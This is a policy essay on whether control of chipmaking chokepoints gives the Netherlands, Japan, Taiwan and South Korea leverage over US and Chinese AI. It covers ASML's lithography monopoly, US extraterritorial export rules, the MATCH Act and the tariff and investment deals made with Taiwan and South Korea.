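# Whether semiconductor chokepoints give the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan leverage over AI

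## What do the four countries control, and what would count as leverage?

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised processors that American companies such as Nvidia design but do not make. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Its factories use lithography machines from the Netherlands and wafers, chemicals and tools from Japan, and the finished processors include memory chips from South Korea. The United States and China lead in AI, but neither can make the most advanced processors without foreign suppliers. Since October 2022, when the US government began to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, governments have argued over who controls each stage of production and how much leverage that control gives.

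A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain with few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way round it. *Market power* is a company's ability to raise prices or choose its customers. *Leverage* is a government's ability to change or constrain another government's decisions because that government depends on it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, clearly has market power, but the Dutch government may not be able to use those machines as leverage over Washington or Beijing. The same distinction applies to companies and governments in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

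### One processor through the chain

Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. The two largest makers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, are Japanese. Before printing each layer of the chip, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, and Tokyo Electron builds most of the machines that apply and develop it. According to *次の10年もASML「1強」／折れたTSMCとサムスン* (2026), an October article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, Japan holds high shares in both chipmaking equipment and advanced materials. No single percentage describes Japan's position, because it covers many products and several competing firms, and the nearest rival differs by product. In wafers, for example, GlobalWafers of Taiwan and Siltronic of Germany also compete.

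The coated wafer then goes into a lithography machine, which projects light onto it by way of a mask carrying the circuit pattern. The light hardens or softens the resist. The factory washes off the soft parts, etches the bare surface, strips what is left of the resist and starts again on the next layer. How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on a simple relation:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ ⁄ NA

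The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Immersion DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air, to about 1.35, so a single exposure can print features down to roughly 36 nanometres. EUV lithography shortens the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. This lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres on today's standard machines, which have an aperture of 0.33, and to about 6 on the newest ones, which have an aperture of 0.55 and cost more than 60 billion yen each, according to FACTA. Chipmakers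 can get below the immersion limit by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last.

Immersion and EUV machines overlap somewhat, but they serve different generations of chip. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan gives the range of immersion machines as the 40-nanometre to 7-nanometre generations and that of EUV as 5 nanometres and below. (These are trade names, and no part of a "5-nanometre" chip need measure five nanometres.) Dylan, who signs the essay with a first name only, led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute before going to Harvard. ASML makes every EUV machine, about 70 a year. It also dominates the market for immersion machines, where Nikon of Japan is its only competitor. Orders exceed what ASML can build. In October, Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand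 capacity* that the company had just had a $13 billion quarter, expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and had customers trying to secure orders as far out as 2030.

TSMC buys these machines for its foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In the third quarter of 2026 it took 75 per cent of foundry revenue, against 6 per cent for Samsung and 5 per cent for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). That figure combines old and new processes, and it depends on how the industry is defined. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecast a 44 per cent share for TSMC for the year, using a broader definition that includes companies making chips for themselves.

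AI depends on the leading edge, the newest production processes, where TSMC has two serious rivals. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Producing in volume is harder than reaching the market first, though, and in the autumn Counterpoint Research still saw Samsung's yield, the proportion of chips that work, as the obstacle to winning advanced orders. TSMC's plants in Arizona also put some of its capacity on US soil, which affects Taiwan's bargaining position even if it leaves the company's market share unchanged.

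TSMC also does the packaging. Its CoWoS process mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a slab of finely wired silicon. Packaging capacity has been as tight as fabrication capacity, and IDC reported a target of 125,000 wafers a month.

The memory in that package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, on a base chip that connects them to the processor. It often limits the speed of the whole device. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the weights arrive. Samsung's HBM4 moves 11.7 gigabits a second on each connection, 박 (2026) reported in the iNews24 article *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. A stack has 2,048 connections, so it delivers about 3 terabytes a second, and eight stacks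 deliver about 24. If a model's weights fill 200 gigabytes, the processor can read them about 120 times a second. A single user can then get at most about 120 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic would not help. One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, but each conversation takes up additional memory.

SK hynix held 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent, according to the rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. Using Korean export statistics, the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as 권 (2026) reported in October in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The change hardly matters for South Korea as a state. Micron matters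 more, since it gives the United States a partial fallback that China lacks. China's CXMT had reached 10 per cent of all DRAM by the second quarter, but Counterpoint Research's HBM table lists only the two Korean firms and Micron.

Memory also offers the clearest current example of market power. Worldwide DRAM revenue was close to $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the volume shipped grew only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Nearly all of the revenue growth came from higher prices. Customers had stopped haggling and were competing to secure supply, and most new factories will not open until 2028. Samsung and SK hynix collect that money whatever the South Korean government does. Their market power would give Seoul leverage only if the government could decide which customers go without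 memory and get something in return.

### Why nobody has copied ASML

EUV light is hard to make and handle. The light source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice and heating the tin to some 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, each built up from hundreds of layers only nanometres thick. Dylan counts more than 450,000 parts in the light source alone and cites development costs in the tens of billions of dollars. Much of the skill also lies with people. ASML stations engineers beside its machines in customers' factories, and they can learn some of the upkeep, such as rewiring around the nozzle of the light source, only by doing it.

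Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984 with help from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, and government subsidies covered about half of its research budget in the early years. American public research also contributed a great deal to EUV. When Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for it in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss started their own consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML got a licence, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company and the only other licence holder, which left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the US patents.

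Canon has invested for years in an alternative to EUV called nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the wafer with a stamp, but the stamps wear out too quickly when the patterns are as fine as EUV's. China is working on its own EUV machine.

The same history explains why the monopoly is not entirely Dutch. ASML still builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, with lasers from Trumpf of Germany. Only Zeiss makes the mirrors. Another subsidiary, HMI, develops inspection tools in San Jose, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut. Although ASML owns Cymer, the US government would have jurisdiction over the San Diego factory if it wanted to stop deliveries.

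### How American parts become American control

Washington can use this dependence without stopping deliveries, because two rules extend US export law to goods made abroad. As an example with invented prices, suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders a €50 million Dutch machine that contains €4 million of controlled US parts.

Under the *de minimis rule*, the US government claims control over foreign goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value. For most goods going to China, that threshold is 25 per cent. Controlled US content makes up 8 per cent of the machine's value, so under that threshold only Dutch law governs the sale. But the US Department of Commerce can set the threshold for a particular kind of machine at zero, as it did in October 2023 for certain ASML immersion models. If such a machine contains even one controlled American part, the seller needs a US licence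 for the whole machine, and the Department can refuse it.

Even if ASML stripped out every American part, it would still face the *foreign direct product rule*, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad using US technology or software. The United States widened this rule in December 2024 to cover chipmaking tools that contain any amount of US-origin integrated circuits. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that "US-origin" here includes any chip made with American machines, which means effectively every chip. A German control board with a Taiwanese chip on it would therefore be enough to bring a machine under the rule. Washington applied the wider rule to ASML machines re-exported from third countries, so an ASML machine with no American parts would still need a US licence if it went to China by way of, say, a factory in Singapore.

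None of the four states has a tool like this. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that US allies can generally put their own exports under licence, but that none has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The Dutch government can require a licence to export a machine from the Netherlands, but it has no comparable claim on the chips that TSMC later makes with that machine. China, by contrast, has recently written extraterritorial controls into its law.

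But CSIS also concludes that the United States does not hold every chokepoint it would need for its China policy and cannot make that policy work alone. American officials have said the same.

### From dependence to leverage

Political scientists call what Washington does with such rules weaponized interdependence. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observed that global networks of finance and information tend to grow lopsided, with most traffic passing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage gained from a position in a network. Farrell and Newman were arguing against an older liberal view, associated with Robert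 Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence usually runs both ways and so discourages coercion.

Farrell and Newman add that a state needs both the hub on its territory and domestic institutions suited to using it. On their account, the United States can draw information from the internet's hubs but lacks the institutions to make them cut other countries off. The gap that CSIS found in allied export law is the same kind of weakness.

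The British political economist Susan Strange's broader concept of *structural power* is "the power to decide how things shall be done", which includes setting the framework within which states and companies deal with one another. In production, that means deciding what gets made, by whom, by what means and on what terms. Dylan, who applies the idea to chips, argues that American dominance in chip design and design software, together with a presence in most other segments, gives Washington this kind of power over the whole industry. ASML, based in Veldhoven, looks formidable as a hub, but in Strange's account structural power lies with whoever set the terms on which it operates.

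From this Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power has to meet before a chokepoint gives it leverage:

1. It controls an asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access to the asset would cost the leading power more than it costs the holder.
3. The holder can withstand escalation, at least for as long as the dispute requires.

EUV machines meet the first condition better than anything else in the chain. TSMC's fabrication and Korean HBM are harder to judge because Intel and Samsung could partly replace TSMC, and Micron could partly replace the Korean suppliers. The second condition depends partly on timing. If ASML stopped delivering, its revenue would fall immediately, but chipmakers could keep using their existing machines until maintenance became a problem. Escalation in the third condition can be vertical, within the same supply chain (for instance, withholding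 Cymer's light sources), or horizontal, extending to finance or military protection.

These conditions are one author's proposal, based on a single negotiation and interviews with former US and Dutch officials. The following sections test them against the export-control dispute, the tariff bargains and the supply cut-offs. The conditions also cover only leverage that comes from threatening to withhold something. If CSIS is right that Washington needs allied governments to pass their own controls, a government might also get something in return for agreeing to help.

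Hopes for chokepoints are still high, especially in Britain. Dylan quotes Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, recommending an "ASML strategy" of "occupying choke points". Sunak told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that full independence in AI was a fiction, and that Britain needed only to make itself "indispensable" in part of the supply chain to protect itself. The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* uses the same word for the country's aim. Dan Howl of BCS, the British professional body for computing, went further, telling Martin (2026), in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, that the Dutch had "the Hormuz strait on AI technology". That comparison overstates Dutch leverage, because the Dutch chokepoint depends on American components and Iran's hold on the strait does not.

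Dylan disagrees, arguing that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage on its own. Cutting off EUV machines would seriously harm the United States, but it would also sacrifice ASML's business, and Dylan calls the outcome mutually assured destruction "at best".

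## Could the Netherlands and Japan set their own terms on chip-tool exports to China?

Dylan based that judgement on the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML selling immersion DUV machines to China. They made the same demand of Japan over its toolmakers. Both governments responded with rules under their own law, so their leverage can be judged by how far those rules departed from what American officials wanted.

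### How the controls tightened, 2019 to 2024

American pressure on Dutch chip-tool exports began with EUV. In 2018 the Dutch government approved a licence to export the technology to China, and American officials tried to get the decision reversed. Sanne van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024) describes meetings between Pentagon officials and their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The Dutch government did not renew the licence when it expired on 30 June 2019. ASML had not shipped an EUV machine to China by then and has not shipped one since.

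Chinese chipmakers could still buy immersion machines and print a layer in several exposures. That method also relies on advanced etching and deposition tools, many of them American. In October 2022 the US government put controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and then asked its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised immersion machines with Prime Minister Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding, which the three governments never published.

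Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They did not name China, but they required a licence to export 23 types of equipment anywhere except 42 friendly countries and regions. The list covered cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, so it affected Tokyo Electron as well as Nikon.

The Dutch rule, published in June 2023, was narrower. It required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in placing one pattern on top of the last, and it matters most when chipmakers use multiple exposures. The rule covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i.

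Four months later, in October 2023, the US government went further with a rule covering machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, including the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, if they were going to plants that make advanced chips. It set the de minimis threshold for these machines at zero. In van der Lugt's view, Washington had overruled the limit the Dutch government had chosen for itself, and had done so for the models whose sales pay for ASML's research.

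In September 2024, 11 months after the United States set its threshold, the Dutch government adopted it and placed the same range, 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres, under its own licensing. This ended the American claim over exports of those machines from the Netherlands and gave the Dutch government back the right to issue the licences.

When the US government widened the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. The Netherlands and Japan received this exemption only after bringing their own export controls close to the American ones.

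### What the negotiators remember

Dylan spent a few weeks interviewing former senior US and Dutch officials who had taken part in these talks, and coded their answers to find out whether ASML had helped the Dutch side. The questions included whether the Netherlands would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure, where Dutch leverage came from, and why Washington had held back the foreign direct product rule. The essay previews a longer paper and does not give the number of interviewees.

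The Dutch and US governments wanted different things. Dutch policy on China had focused on reducing dependence on imports, and export controls were expensive. In 2024 China accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machine sales, and the company spent €16 billion with suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. One former US official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

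Still, the Dutch seem to have got something for their agreement. American companies took losses first, and Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, was hit hardest. Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, publicly called the October 2022 controls a "down payment" to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game". The Dutch had long complained that American tools were helping Chinese firms make up for the lack of EUV. Van der Lugt remembers the order of events differently, writing that the October measures left etching out until Dutch companies objected. In either version, American toolmakers lost some of their Chinese business partly because of Dutch complaints.

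The Netherlands also got time. Five months passed between the January understanding and the Dutch rule, and in September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024. China reportedly received 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent. Dylan adds that even the zero threshold was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

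Dylan nonetheless concludes that most of this was not leverage. Washington would not have restricted its own companies in 2022 unless it had expected the controls to hurt Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, including the five months. The autumn licences did go beyond what American officials thought they had been promised, and when the officials found out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. The Dutch government revoked licences for the 2050i and 2100i in January 2024. The number of machines ASML was selling had surprised the government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. Much of the surge therefore reflects ASML filling orders while it could, and is little evidence of what the Dutch state could obtain.

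The strongest threat the Dutch could have made was to withhold ASML's machines, but none of the former US officials interviewed gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. The main reason for the delay was the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies, though some officials had also worried that allies would redesign their machines without American parts. After the surge of 2023, several officials thought they should have pushed harder and sooner.

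These are recollections, and former officials have some reason to remember their restraint as generosity. Their regret about moving too slowly may owe much to sales figures they saw later. Their silence about retaliation is hard to interpret because the Dutch never threatened it. Washington may have considered a Dutch cut-off and dismissed it, or nobody may have given it much thought. The worry about redesigned machines also suggests that ASML's position restrained Washington a little, because using the rule too freely might have weakened it for the future.

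Dylan chose ASML as the case most likely to show leverage, so a weak result there is also evidence against leverage from weaker chokepoints. But the result depended on one administration's attitude to its allies. The published rules are firmer evidence than the interviews because they do not depend on anyone's memory. They show that the Dutch threshold moved to the American one within a year. The Dutch influenced the pace of the controls and who shared the cost, but had much less influence over which machines China could buy.

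### ASML as a European asset

Van der Lugt accepts that Washington coerced the Netherlands, and writes that American officials even brought US support for Ukraine into the talks. But she thinks the Netherlands did badly because it negotiated alone, while the EU's larger members worried about American subsidies for electric cars and saw ASML as something to trade for relief from them. In her view, those members should have treated ASML's lithography as Europe's main leverage for obtaining the semiconductor technology the EU lacks.

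National governments are responsible for export control, and in June 2023 the Dutch government decided what its security required. Van der Lugt argues that when Washington overrode that decision in October, the dispute became one about trade, which is the EU's responsibility. She wants the member states to consider the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since the end of 2023 that allows the Union to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on investment or public contracts, and export restrictions.

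Acting through the EU would improve the Dutch position. Washington would have to retaliate against a much larger economy, so Dylan's condition about withstanding escalation would be easier to meet, and the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf would be on the same side as ASML. But Cymer's factory would still be in San Diego, and using the instrument requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Van der Lugt shows that Europe has something Washington needs, but she gives no case in which the EU used that leverage, and the member states did not try to in 2023.

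### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would largely remove the US administration's choice to work with allies at their own pace. Republican and Democratic members introduced it on 2 April 2026. As introduced, it would give the State and Commerce Departments 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories concerned, and they would meanwhile ask allies to adopt matching controls. By day 150, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied country making such equipment had done so, or name the countries that had not.

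The two departments would have to issue regulations extending US control to equipment from the countries on that list. They could claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves, or restrict the use of essential components already under US law. For example, Washington could forbid the use of an American-made laser in a Dutch machine without claiming jurisdiction over the machine. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and only if allies were already taking concrete steps to comply.

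The bill covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the thresholds of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, which the two governments had spent two years on, would no longer matter. The bill also covers several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. Existing factories in China whose owners are based outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an, would be exempt. An ally that adopted the controls could regain its own licensing authority, but Washington would have to reimpose American control if the ally later weakened them. The law would expire after five years.

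The bill's servicing clause may matter more than its ban on sales. It would require the US government to refuse licences for servicing at the Chinese factories the bill covers, and it defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. American toolmakers such as Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The bill's supporters say this gap is a security problem and gives allied companies an unfair advantage, and that years of negotiation have not closed it.

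ChinaTalk doubts some experts' prediction that imported chipmaking machines in China would stop working within a year without the manufacturers' help. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese, hired locally, and could keep working for the factories. Spare parts would be harder to find, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply some replacement lasers. Chinese toolmakers are already at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, but not in lithography, so losing ASML's machines could set back advanced chipmaking in China for years.

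That difference leaves Japan worse placed than the Netherlands. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies the bill would affect. Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in etching and deposition, so the United States has other suppliers for much of what Tokyo Electron makes, and China is developing its own. If Japan refused to match the American controls, both powers could partly work around it. The loudest public opposition has come from The Hague and Brussels.

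The Dutch government first tried cooperation, joining Pax Silica in June in the hope of persuading Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary (Darroch 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Pax Silica is a US-led group for coordinating chip and AI supply chains, and its members include Japan and South Korea. The bill still advanced. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, it gained support in November because press reports had linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, a matter unrelated to Dutch policy.

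Dutch officials then objected much more sharply. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, and JP Morgan has cut its 2028 revenue forecast for the company by 10 per cent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster.

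The Netherlands had more European support this time than in 2023. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

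快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported that some people in the Netherlands have also called for protective measures at the European level. But Šefčovič offered closer coordination with Washington and did not announce a countermeasure. The six governments opposing the American bill are also well short of the 15 needed to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and opposing a bill commits them to much less than retaliating against it would.

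European governments have made Washington back down over extraterritorial controls before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, doubts that this would happen again, because those governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the revenue of a few companies. Another difference is that a Dutch order to keep supplying China could not make Cymer send the lasers.

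Dutch ministers also have to persuade Congress, where appeals to the alliance may carry less weight than they did in Biden's White House. When European officials complained to the current administration, it replied that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited by 葉. ChinaTalk points out that this helps the administration in its dealings with Beijing, because it can say it has no choice. The same argument may help it with The Hague.

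As of 7 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law, and its supporters were still trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version of that bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improved the prospects for chip restrictions in general but did not settle whether the MATCH Act would pass. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma met spoed naar VS om ASML-exportbeperking* (2026) reported that a vote was expected in the middle of the month. Sjoerdsma had dropped out of a state visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December, and his government was already preparing for the bill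 to pass.

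## What have Taiwan and South Korea obtained from the United States?

American officials want the Netherlands and Japan to sell less to China. They mainly want Taiwan and South Korea to build factories in the United States, and have used tariffs to pressure them to do so. Taiwan and South Korea have had some bargaining power because American data centres depend on their chips.

### Taiwan's agreement

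Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026. Under its terms, which appear in the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan is also to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which commit it to repaying lenders if the companies default. In return, the US government agreed to cut its "reciprocal" tariff, the general tariff President Trump introduced in 2025, from 20 to 15 per cent for Taiwanese goods. A fuller trade agreement followed in February. Taiwan undertook to remove or lower 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and planned to buy nearly $85 billion of American fuel, aircraft and power equipment by 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. (USTR is the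 office of the US trade representative.)

The February agreement still needed review by Taiwan's legislature, and in the same month the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs. In November the administration proposed replacements under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair trade practices. The headline rates run from 20 to 40 per cent, but Taiwan's would stay at the agreed 15, so the agreement has kept some of its value. The rate is weak evidence of leverage from chips, because The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) lists the same 15 per cent cap for Japan, South Korea, the EU and Switzerland, which has no company like TSMC, and a 10 per cent cap for Singapore.

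The terms on chips are more specific to Taiwan and concern duties under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports for national security reasons. During the approved construction period, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

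Suppose a company makes 100,000 wafers a month in Taiwan, all for American customers, and starts building a US plant with a capacity of 40,000. During construction it can ship all 100,000 duty-free (2.5 × 40,000). When the plant opens, the allowance falls to 60,000 (1.5 × 40,000), and the plant's own 40,000 wafers make up the difference. The company sells as many wafers free of duty as before, but it now makes two-fifths of them in the United States. In general, if *s* is the share of its capacity in the United States and it exports everything else there, it pays no duty once

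1.5s = 1 − s, so s = 40 per cent

A company that also sells outside the United States needs less. If it ships only half of its non-US output to the United States, 25 per cent is enough.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the administration wants to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Neither fact sheet contains that target. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called it unrealistic and insists that the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen in Taiwan first. Still, the quota rewards companies for moving towards the target.

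The quota has so far given Taiwanese companies little benefit because the US chip tariff is narrow. The 25 per cent duty that took effect in January 2026 covers a small group of advanced processors and exempts those imported for US data centres. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that a review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. Lutnick has since promised a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. If companies from any country can earn such an exemption, Taiwan's preference will be worth less.

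TSMC has kept raising its American investment. It had pledged $165 billion by the time of the agreement, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes largely to the threat of tariffs. TSMC added $100 billion in July and another $100 billion on 4 December, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, broke ground with Trump on a fifth factory near Phoenix, bringing the total to $365 billion. The site is to have 12 factories, at least two of them for packaging, and will eventually run TSMC's forthcoming A14 process, which is more advanced than today's 2-nanometre one, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

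These commitments did not get Taiwan everything it wanted from the United States, which held back arms sales to the island in 2026. They also have not freed TSMC from American export law. The company had little choice but to comply with the US foundry rule of November 2026, because it makes its chips with American tools and is therefore subject to the foreign direct product rule.

### Is Taiwan paying to become less necessary?

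Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in November that Taiwan was "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI. According to Voice of America (2026), he borrowed a metaphor from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin wrote that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to get one because Taiwan can quickly make whatever Silicon Valley designs. He also rejected the charge that Taiwan had weakened the American chip industry, which Trump has repeatedly said Taiwan "stole".

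The State Department responded by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming TSMC's investment, which it said would "further advance domestic chip manufacturing in the United States". Lutnick has said more bluntly that the administration will "bring it all over" to make the United States self-sufficient. The Council on Foreign Relations reports fears in Taiwan that the United States is trying to make the island expendable. Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's science council, has said that Taiwan will not let its chip industry be "hollowed out".

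Lin is right about the present, since American factories made less than 10 per cent of the world's wafers in 2024 and Taiwanese companies make more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects the move to be difficult, because Taiwan took decades to build up its suppliers and skilled workers, and manufacturing in the United States costs more. But greater dependence on Taiwan gives the United States more reason to reduce it, and TSMC is now giving it the means to do so.

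TSMC may lose little by building factories in Arizona. Its American customers will depend on its engineers and processes wherever the factories are, so it could keep its market power. Taiwan's government stands to lose more, because the Arizona factories are under American jurisdiction and could presumably keep running, at least for a while, if Taipei ever stopped exports.

### South Korea's memory boom

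SK hynix and Samsung have had a very good year. South Korea's chip exports reached a record $44.8 billion in June 2026, triple the figure a year earlier, and exports to the United States rose almost fivefold, to $6.5 billion. The Korean trade ministry attributed the record to surging demand for memory and higher prices, according to 凤凰网's *李在明：要千方百计加速推进大型芯片项目* (2026).

In response, Deputy Trade Representative Rick Switzer told the Korean trade minister in June that the United States deserved part of the two companies' profits because American purchases had helped to produce them, according to an industry source quoted in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026). A senior Korean official confirmed that the Americans had made the claim, but the trade ministry said it knew nothing about it and the Office of the US Trade Representative did not comment. In July Lutnick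 publicly called on both companies to build memory factories in the United States. By September the two governments were discussing chip investments as part of their wider trade talks, according to *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans* (Wang, 2026).

On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including South Korea, had unreasonable policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity. South Korean goods already faced a 12.5 per cent US tariff over forced labour, and USTR proposed adding up to 2.5 percentage points, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). The total would stay within the 15 per cent ceiling from the 2025 trade deal, in which South Korea pledged $350 billion of investment. But USTR warned that the rate could rise to 25 per cent if talks failed or South Korea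 did not keep its commitments.

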